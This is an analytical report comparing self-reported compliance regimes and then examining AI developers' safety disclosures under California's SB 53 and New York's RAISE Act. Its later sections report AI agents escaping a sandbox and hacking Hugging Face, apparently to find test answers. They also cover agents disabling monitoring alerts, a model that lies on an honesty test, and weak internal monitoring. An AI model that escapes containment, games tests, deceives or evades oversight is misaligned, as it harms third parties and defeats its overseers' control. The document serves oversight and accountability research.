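New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

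If all 17 were real violations, the department had caught about 6% of them. Some may not have been, since the Comptroller called them potential violations and the department did not agree to investigate them fully. Even so, the comparison works much like a backcheck. If nobody had repeated the department's review, its finding of one problem among 32 companies would have left the impression that almost every employer was following the rules.

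The department could not rely on complaints to find violations. It received very few, and few candidates would have known that they had anything to complain about. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

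The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department may do so.

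The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, with algorithmic decision-making among the priorities. Legislators elsewhere have drawn different lessons from New York's experience. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to candidates but no bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

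### Nursing homes that rated themselves

Since 2008, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, has posted a rating of one to five stars for nearly every American nursing home. Homes therefore could not escape attention by publishing nothing, as New York's employers often could. The rating was based on state inspections, but homes reported their own staffing and much of the data on residents' health, and good figures could earn them extra stars.

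Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, found that one-star nursing homes typically lost 8% of their market share after the ratings appeared, while five-star homes gained over 6%. Families were paying attention to the ratings, as supporters of disclosure would hope, but this also made it more profitable for homes to report flattering figures. Few families could check those figures, for example by counting the nurses on a night shift.

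Until 2018, each US nursing home reported its staffing for the two weeks before its annual inspection. Medicare then switched to daily payroll records. *It's Almost Like a Ghost Town* (Rau 2018, *New York Times*) reported that seven in ten homes showed lower staffing under the new method, by an average of 12%.

Some of the earlier figures may have been accurate for the two weeks they covered. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found from the payroll records that homes added staff around inspections and cut back afterwards. A home that did this could file a true report and still mislead families. Payroll records solved the problem of invented figures, and because they cover the whole year, they also solved this one.

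*Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) used hospital bills to check nursing homes' own reports of residents' injuries. Of the falls that had put residents in hospital between 2011 and 2015, the homes had reported only 57.5%. Some omissions were probably careless rather than deliberate, and because the study started from hospital bills, it could not detect falls that a home reported by mistake. But whatever the reason for the omissions, they would mislead a family comparing homes by their injury rates, and the family might well choose the home with the least complete reports.

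Inspectors visited every home regularly and wrote public reports, but they did not prevent this because inspecting a home is different from checking the numbers it files.

### A yearly lottery for lobbyists

Lobbyists in Washington must file quarterly reports on their clients, their income or expenses, and the parts of government they approached, as well as twice-yearly reports on their political contributions. Anyone can read these reports online. Congress requires its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check a random sample every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), its 19th such review, covers a sample of 101 of 71,497 quarterly reports and 160 of 35,735 contribution reports.

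Lobbyists could document the income or expenses in an estimated 94% of the quarterly reports, and the names of all the lobbyists who had worked for the client in 80%. The law does not require them to keep such documents, so a missing document does not prove that a report was false. The estimates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, or up to 14 for contacts with federal agencies.

The biggest problem was undisclosed past jobs. Lobbyists must disclose whether they have held certain government posts, such as working for a member of Congress, and about 22% of quarterly reports may have left out at least one. GAO staff looked for these omissions by searching lobbying firms' websites and LegiStorm, a database of people who work in politics, which a journalist or a rival could also have done. The previous year's review, GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), had put the figure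 at 21%, so public scrutiny was evidently not removing even errors that the public could find.

To check contributions, GAO compared the lobbyists' reports with the Federal Election Commission's public records. It drew 80 reports that listed contributions and 80 that listed none, and found omissions in 10 and 4 of them. Reports with contributions make up about 29% of the total, so the overall error rate is

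0.29 × 10/80 + 0.71 × 4/80 ≈ 7%.

All 14 lobbyists amended their reports, though one added only one of two missing contributions. Lobbyists also amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports, three of them after learning that GAO would review them but before any interviews. The prospect of a check led a few people to reread their filings, just as it changed how Javanese villages spent their money.

There is little sign that GAO's reviews deter filers who have not been selected. Between 2016 and 2025, the estimated share of contribution reports with omissions ranged from 2% to 7%, with no statistically significant trend. The samples are too small to detect a modest improvement, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the reviews. But a quarterly report has only about a one in 700 chance of selection, and a firm that files 100 a year has a 13% chance of having at least one selected.

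GAO needs about 100 reports to estimate an error rate to within 10 percentage points, whether lobbyists file 7,000 or 70,000. To deter lying, it would have to give each report a high enough chance of being checked, so ten times as many reports would require ten times as many checks. A small random audit programme can therefore cheaply show Congress how accurate the reports are while doing very little to make them more accurate.

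A lobbyist selected for audit also has little to fear. GAO names everyone in its sample but reports errors only as totals, so readers cannot tell who made them. The law allows civil penalties of up to $200,000 per violation and up to five years in prison, but the federal prosecutors responsible for enforcing it reported no civil or criminal action in 2025. Penalties have been rare, and a $125,000 settlement with a firm accused of repeatedly failing to file was the largest ever when the Justice Department (2015) announced it.

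Prosecutors spend most of their effort on missing reports. Congress referred 12,391 cases of failure to file for the years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed in about 46% of them. Many of the remaining cases involve people who no longer work for the firm concerned. The prosecutors' office handles the referrals with one full-time coordinator, three part-time paralegals and lawyers as needed.

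Confusing rules don't explain the errors well, since 85 of 95 lobbyists told GAO that the quarterly reports were very or somewhat easy to complete, though they may have been reluctant to tell an auditor otherwise. In its latest review, GAO also found that it had miscalculated some of its own results for nine years, understating the share of reports that lobbyists could document by up to 11 percentage points, and it publicly corrected the figures.

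### Cybersecurity scores for defence contractors

The US Defense Department relied on self-assessment even where foreign spies were the main concern. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements, on matters such as passwords and network access. For years most of them judged their own compliance. From late 2020 they had to file a score between −203 and a perfect 110. The department did not publish the scores, partly because a list of badly protected contractors would help attackers, so outsiders could not help check them.

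The Defense Department's inspector general examined ten contractors for *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* (2019) and found that they had not consistently implemented the security requirements. Some lacked basics such as strong passwords. Ten firms are too few to estimate how common these failures were among contractors.

One later case shows how far a reported score could be from the true one. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit. Without a whistleblower, a contractor might have kept a false score indefinitely, but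 one case cannot show how many contractors did.

The department has since moved towards outside checks. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, many contractors that handle this information will need certification from an accredited assessor every three years, and one of their own senior officials must affirm their compliance every year in between. Others may still assess themselves. The department began phasing the programme into contracts in November 2025 and planned to use outside assessors more widely a year later, so it is too early to know whether security has improved.

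In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that certification would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. These figures leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors had already agreed to meet them. That is reasonable as accounting, but the programme will cost much more for firms that overstated their scores, since they must also pay for the security they had claimed to have.

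The programme still has a weakness in that contractors choose and pay their assessors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. Accreditation may help, but the Gujarat auditors also needed approval.

### Vague duties, weak penalties and unclear coverage

Each regime had several faults at once. The table compares the regimes on the two faults that varied most between them and on the evidence a checker could use.

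| Regime | How clear was the duty? | What determined whether it applied? | What could a checker compare the statement with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK slavery statements | Firms largely chose what to write | Turnover | Records held by firms and their suppliers |
| New York hiring tools | Set calculations, with room for choice over the data | The employer's view of how it used the tool | Hiring data held by employers and software vendors |
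| Nursing-home ratings | Defined measures | Taking part in federal health programmes | Payroll records and hospital bills |
| Lobbying reports | Most lobbyists found it easy to follow | Income and time spent lobbying | Election records, career histories, lobbyists' files |
| Defence cybersecurity | 110 listed requirements | The contract | The contractor's own systems |

Vague duties explain much of the British record, but they cannot fully explain the failures elsewhere. Homes failed to report over 40% of falls that put a resident in hospital, even though such falls are easy to define. Clear wording did make the failures easier to measure. Researchers could quantify missing falls and missing contributions, but nobody could say what share of slavery statements is false when the law barely specifies what a true one would contain.

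Weak penalties could explain more of the cases. The British government never enforced section 54, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under New York's law by 2025. But lobbyists also faced almost no risk of punishment, and most of their reports were sound. They may have had less to gain from misreporting. A lobbyist loses little by reporting $60,000 in fees from a client, while a nursing home with an extra star in its rating attracts more residents. An enforcer with few auditors should therefore concentrate on the claims that bring in money or keep a firm out of trouble.

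The two figures cover different groups, so comparing them directly can't show that random audits made lobbyists honest. The British estimate of over a third counts all eligible firms, including those that published nothing. GAO's 94% counts only filed reports. GAO doesn't review people who lobby without registering, or try to establish whether registered lobbyists reported all their lobbying. The British regime would also have looked better if a similar check had covered only the slavery statements that firms had published.

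Random audits of filed statements cannot reach a firm that files nothing, so auditing without pursuing missing statements would give dishonest firms a reason not to file. The enforcer needs a separate list of covered firms. Such a list is fairly easy to compile when coverage depends on turnover, but harder when it depends on how much weight a manager gives to a computer's score. According to Timko and Schmidt, the New York Comptroller's staff looked for unlisted users of hiring tools in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints. The city's own review had covered only companies that academics and civil-liberties researchers had already found, all of which had published an audit.

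## AI developers' safety statements under public scrutiny

Whether California's SB 53 covers an AI developer depends on its revenue, which outsiders can often find out, and on how much computing power it used for training, which they usually have to estimate. The legislature therefore asked the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether anyone except the developer can tell whom the law covers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, partly addresses this problem by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

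### What developers must publish

New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Large frontier developers now have much the same duties under both laws.

| Document | Who can read it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anyone | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
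| Report on a new or substantially changed model, including summaries of its risk assessments | Anyone | By the day of release |
| Summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | State officials | Every three months, unless the developer arranges another schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | State officials | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

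The public sees the framework and the report on each model, but not the summaries of assessments of internal use. Those summaries cover some of the claims that are hardest for outsiders to check, such as how a company monitors AI systems working inside its own network. California had planned to make developers publish these assessments but dropped the requirement before the bill passed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

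New York's office will have broad power to write rules and may consider requiring developers to publish more. No California agency has comparable power under SB 53.

### Who can punish a false statement

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also bans large frontier developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The same good-faith exemption applies to both bans, and New York has copied these rules.

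California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's bill once had a limit of $10 million, and New York lowered its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the earlier theoretical example, a $1 million fine would have deterred nobody without a loss of reputation. In both laws the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

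Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. A customer, rival or watchdog that catches a developer lying can complain to the attorney general or tell the press, but cannot sue under either law. Allowing private suits would have given readers a financial reason to check statements instead of leaving the work to others. It would also have encouraged weak lawsuits, since settling can cost a company less than defending itself.

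### Reports from inside

An employee may know that a statement is false when outside readers cannot tell. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate that the developer has broken the law. It also may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. In both cases the employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, but not proof. A materially false compliance statement breaks the law, so the protection covers these employees when they report one.

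If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can bring such cases themselves, the only private right to sue that National Law Review identifies in SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

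SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps. The legislature removed contractors from it, which matters because developers use outside testers. Employees outside safety roles must rely on an older California law that protects people who report violations to the authorities. SB 53 does not protect anyone for going to a journalist, and it offers no reward for reporting. The amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no section on whistleblowers.

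Whistleblowing under SB 53 also adds little to public disclosure, because the public cannot request the employees' reports. From 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. A whistleblower's report is more useful for triggering a targeted audit. An official can use it to decide where to look, but someone with access to the evidence still has to establish whether the employee is right.

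Employees must also be willing to speak up. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If employees are afraid to raise concerns, their silence is weak evidence that a company's statements are true.

### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 argue that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to produce the missing evidence. Developers have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions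 and requires them to explain what they did. Government bodies then verify the claims.

Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has also argued for flexibility. According to The Midas Project's summary, he thinks AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead instead, and it may be a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little.

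OpenAI's changes to its cybersecurity tests support Ball. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says that in April 2025 it introduced a simulated network for testing hacking skills. It replaced its set of hacking puzzles in July and added more network scenarios in August, in November and for the February 2026 release. A law that named the April 2025 tests would have been out of date within months.

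Disclosure requirements were also easier to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed SB 53 in 2025 after its author, Scott Wiener, softened it in response to industry objections.

SB 53 does not require any official to compare a developer's published claims with its internal records. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

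Ball's argument is about who should write the standards. It is a much weaker argument against checking whether a developer followed the standard it wrote, because each year's audit can use that year's framework. A flexible rule arguably needs more checking than a fixed one, since outsiders cannot learn from experience what compliance looks like when the rule keeps changing.

Another worry is that the ban on false statements will make companies say less. One objection in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong is that the easiest way for a company to avoid legal risk is to not talk about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption should reduce this danger, and companies must still publish the required documents. But they can write those documents in vaguer language and stop volunteering information in interviews and blog posts, so readers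 would lose some of the detail they need to find contradictions.

### OpenAI's disputed safeguard clause

The Midas Project has documented disputes at four developers. It campaigns for stricter rules and presents these cases as evidence that current rules are failing, so its interpretations call for more caution than the scores and policies it cites.

In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI denied that its framework required safeguards against deception by the model. Yet OpenAI had written in the system card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project points out that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would have missed this acknowledgement and had no reason to suspect a dispute.

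Nolan reported that the Midas Project also doubted OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI answered with internal judgements that outsiders could not examine.

The question came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Newer models than GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack, so it did not show that OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

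Another argument about wording concerned the Critical rating in OpenAI's framework, which is above High. At that rating, the company promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The definition includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that the models met this definition on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after its review.

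Readers could identify the contested clause in February but had no authority to decide what it meant. No public ruling has settled the dispute.

### Google's missing evaluation

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to evaluate a model again when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new risk evaluations.

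A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had also run additional evaluations, which had shown that launching the model was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model.

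If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and outsiders exposed the error by comparing a test score with the next product release. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the 31.1% score was for Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra time that Deep Think spends on each problem. An auditor could settle the question quickly by asking Google for its records of which model it was running.

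Google may also have kept its promise by running the additional evaluations, even if it did not publish them. SB 53 is stricter because a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its assessments whenever it releases a "substantially modified" model. However, each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so Google could have complied with the law by reasonably concluding that this change was not. Most readers would probably consider a jump of over 50 percentage points substantial.

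### xAI's broken threshold

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a fairly complete safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at an international summit in Seoul. The framework contained an unusually clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it has indicated it believes to be false. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

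xAI's explanation was that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project objected that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own. xAI kept the model on the market, and SB 53 did not yet apply, so the company had broken only a voluntary promise, if it had broken one at all.

This is the clearest breach among the four cases and the easiest for outsiders to catch, because they needed only to compare two numbers. On this account, xAI apparently reported the score accurately and then failed to follow its policy. Publicity would enforce compliance poorly if developers learned from such cases to leave out the score.

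xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%. (The Midas Project's article calls this an honesty rate, but the figure is just below the threshold only if it measures dishonesty.) The result recalls the Japanese companies that reported income just under the level at which the government would publish it. A single score is not evidence of manipulation, and xAI may simply have trained the model until it was honest enough to pass, which is what a threshold should encourage. It may instead have made the model better at this particular test without making it more honest elsewhere.

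### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to apply specific safeguards or pause development when its models reached certain capabilities. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. The Midas Project describes the new document as much thinner, saying it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not meet the safety thresholds.

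Outsiders compared published policies and found that Anthropic had weakened its commitments, but they did not expose a false statement. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". An auditor who checked compliance with the weaker framework would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it requires less.

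Having two policies also makes a developer's statements harder to check, because readers have to know which promises are legally binding. This can confuse even reporters who follow the subject. Nolan described OpenAI's commitments under its Preparedness Framework as legally binding in her February article and as voluntary in her July one. Even after moving a promise into a voluntary document, a developer may not lie about keeping it, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

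Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for changing it. He wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make any unreasonable judgements.

Karnofsky's account fits the deterrence inequality. A strict promise raises the gain from a false statement, because the developer can avoid a costly pause by reporting that its model is below the threshold. Dropping the promise may therefore make the developer's statements more accurate but its policy less protective. A regulator that wants both strict commitments and honest reports has to check reports more often as commitments become more expensive to keep.

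### What outsiders could establish

| Developer | What outsiders compared | What they could not check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The framework with the system card | Evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy | OpenAI disputed the breach, and no public ruling followed |
| Google | Test scores and release dates with the framework | Which model was running, and the additional evaluations | Google defended the launch |
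| xAI | The model's score with the framework's limit | Whether the limit was meant to cover coding models | xAI claimed an exception and released the model |
| Anthropic | New policies with the old one | Whether pressure had influenced earlier judgements | Anthropic defended the changes |

In each case, outsiders found something missing, late or inconsistent in what a company had published. The Midas Project did the same in September 2026, when it complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised. These discoveries are useful, and a state agency might have taken far longer to make them. But outsiders did not prove in any of these cases that a developer had lied about facts only it could see. Google's case is the closest, but the crucial fact there is still an inference.

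This does not show that the developers' other claims are true. A lie that readers cannot detect would not appear in any list of disputes, so we can't tell from the four visible cases how common such lies are. Finding out would take random checks against internal records.

The Midas Project reports no case of a company withdrawing a model or restoring an old commitment in response to these complaints. Google did answer questions it might otherwise have ignored. Scrutiny may also have prevented other breaches, which this kind of evidence would miss.

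### Scorecards

Some organisations review many developers at once instead of waiting for a dispute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses nine leading companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Readers who followed only one of these companies could have missed that the others had made similar changes.

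The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts from 30 countries contributed, found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked. The Midas Project, which cites the report, adds that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. The number of frameworks shows how widely disclosure has spread, but it doesn't show whether the 12 companies followed what they had written.

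A scorecard based on public documents can measure how much companies promise and disclose. Suppose two developers write that they monitor all internal use of their models, but only one of them does. Both would receive the same mark for the claim. A third developer that admitted to monitoring only 80% might score lower than the one that lied. Scorecards can put useful pressure on companies that publish little, but they can also reward false statements unless someone checks a sample of the claims.

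### The facts that came out after an accident

Important facts about OpenAI's internal controls became public because another company noticed an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment that in this case could connect to the outside only through a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers.

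Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. It announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident even to the state. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

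Outside researchers later found other cases of OpenAI's agents interacting with websites in ways the company had not intended. Outsiders can therefore discover some hidden failures when AI systems leave traces outside the company's network. But the researchers did not find most of what the state later learned. California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

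OpenAI also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. In October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. These admissions show why an outsider could not safely rely on a statement like the one OpenAI made in February about monitoring its internal use of Codex. They do not prove that the February statement was false, because they may concern other models, other kinds of use or later months.

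California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges in part that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If the state proves this, it will have exposed a false claim about non-public facts. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

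Even if California wins, the case will be weak evidence that readers can catch such claims without help, because an accident, an alert victim and an official investigation all came first. OpenAI's disclosures also helped, although the state complains that they were incomplete.

### What the states have done

News reports describe California's claims against OpenAI as public nuisance and unfair competition. By early December 2026, no state had been reported as seeking penalties under SB 53 itself, so the law's ban on false statements remained untested in court. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. California is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give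 up profits from the disputed practices, which could cost the company far more.

Other states also reacted to the attack. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. California Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

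The states responded to the hack within weeks, but none has announced any action over the Midas Project's February complaint. It was reasonable to prioritize the hack, because a successful attack on another company is far more serious than a disputed clause. But developers have therefore had little reason to expect an investigation into a false statement that has not yet led to visible harm.

Enforcement driven by accidents also falls most heavily on developers whose failures become known. When KQED reported on the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. By November, Meta had also said its AI systems had hacked into places they should not have. Developers that have reported nothing may have better controls, worse monitoring or a stronger preference for secrecy, and readers cannot tell which from their published statements.

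## Audits of AI developers with inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to show a few outsiders some of the evidence behind their published statements. Much of what the public has learned from this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. METR mostly checks whether a developer's claims about risk are right and well supported, and only sometimes whether the developer followed its own framework, so its reviews are not quite compliance audits. But its staff read documents that the public cannot, so comparing their conclusions with the published statements gives some idea of what ordinary readers miss.

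### What the public version left out

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of July 15. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A misaligned AI system acts on aims its developer did not intend.

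Three METR researchers read Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the rating could become false as models improve, and Anthropic might keep publishing it in good faith.

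The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a description of how monitoring failed could help someone evade it. But the public report still gave readers too favourable an impression, and they had no way to find out, unlike Milgrom's buyer, who sees only the best items but knows to assume that the rest are no better.

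This was a light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they were comparing two documents by the same company and had little chance of noticing factual errors in the internal one. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and details of method, but none of its conclusions. The veto still matters because the public would not normally hear about a blocked review.

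An auditor who sees both the full and redacted versions of a report can also judge whether the company was right to withhold something. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought the redactions were justified on balance.

### A true statement that told readers too little

Another section of the August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version's answer was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have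 been more informative than "less than two".

"Less than two" is true whether the figure is 1.97 or 1.1, so an auditor who checked only whether the statement was false would have passed it. METR had also seen the underlying figures and could tell readers how close they were to the limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

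METR had much more access for this work than Jurkovic and colleagues had for theirs. Over about 11 weeks, it received internal data and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The data included scores for unreleased models, though METR did not ask to use those models itself. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

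Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to reveal where a redaction affected its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is probably better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR has less to gain from a flattering answer.

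### Mistakes found during reviews

A smaller error in an earlier report shows more clearly why access to raw evidence matters. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used its models, that the models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the company's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one.

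Nobody could have discovered this from the summary. METR also had larger objections, including the sample size, the framing of the survey questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it agreed because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

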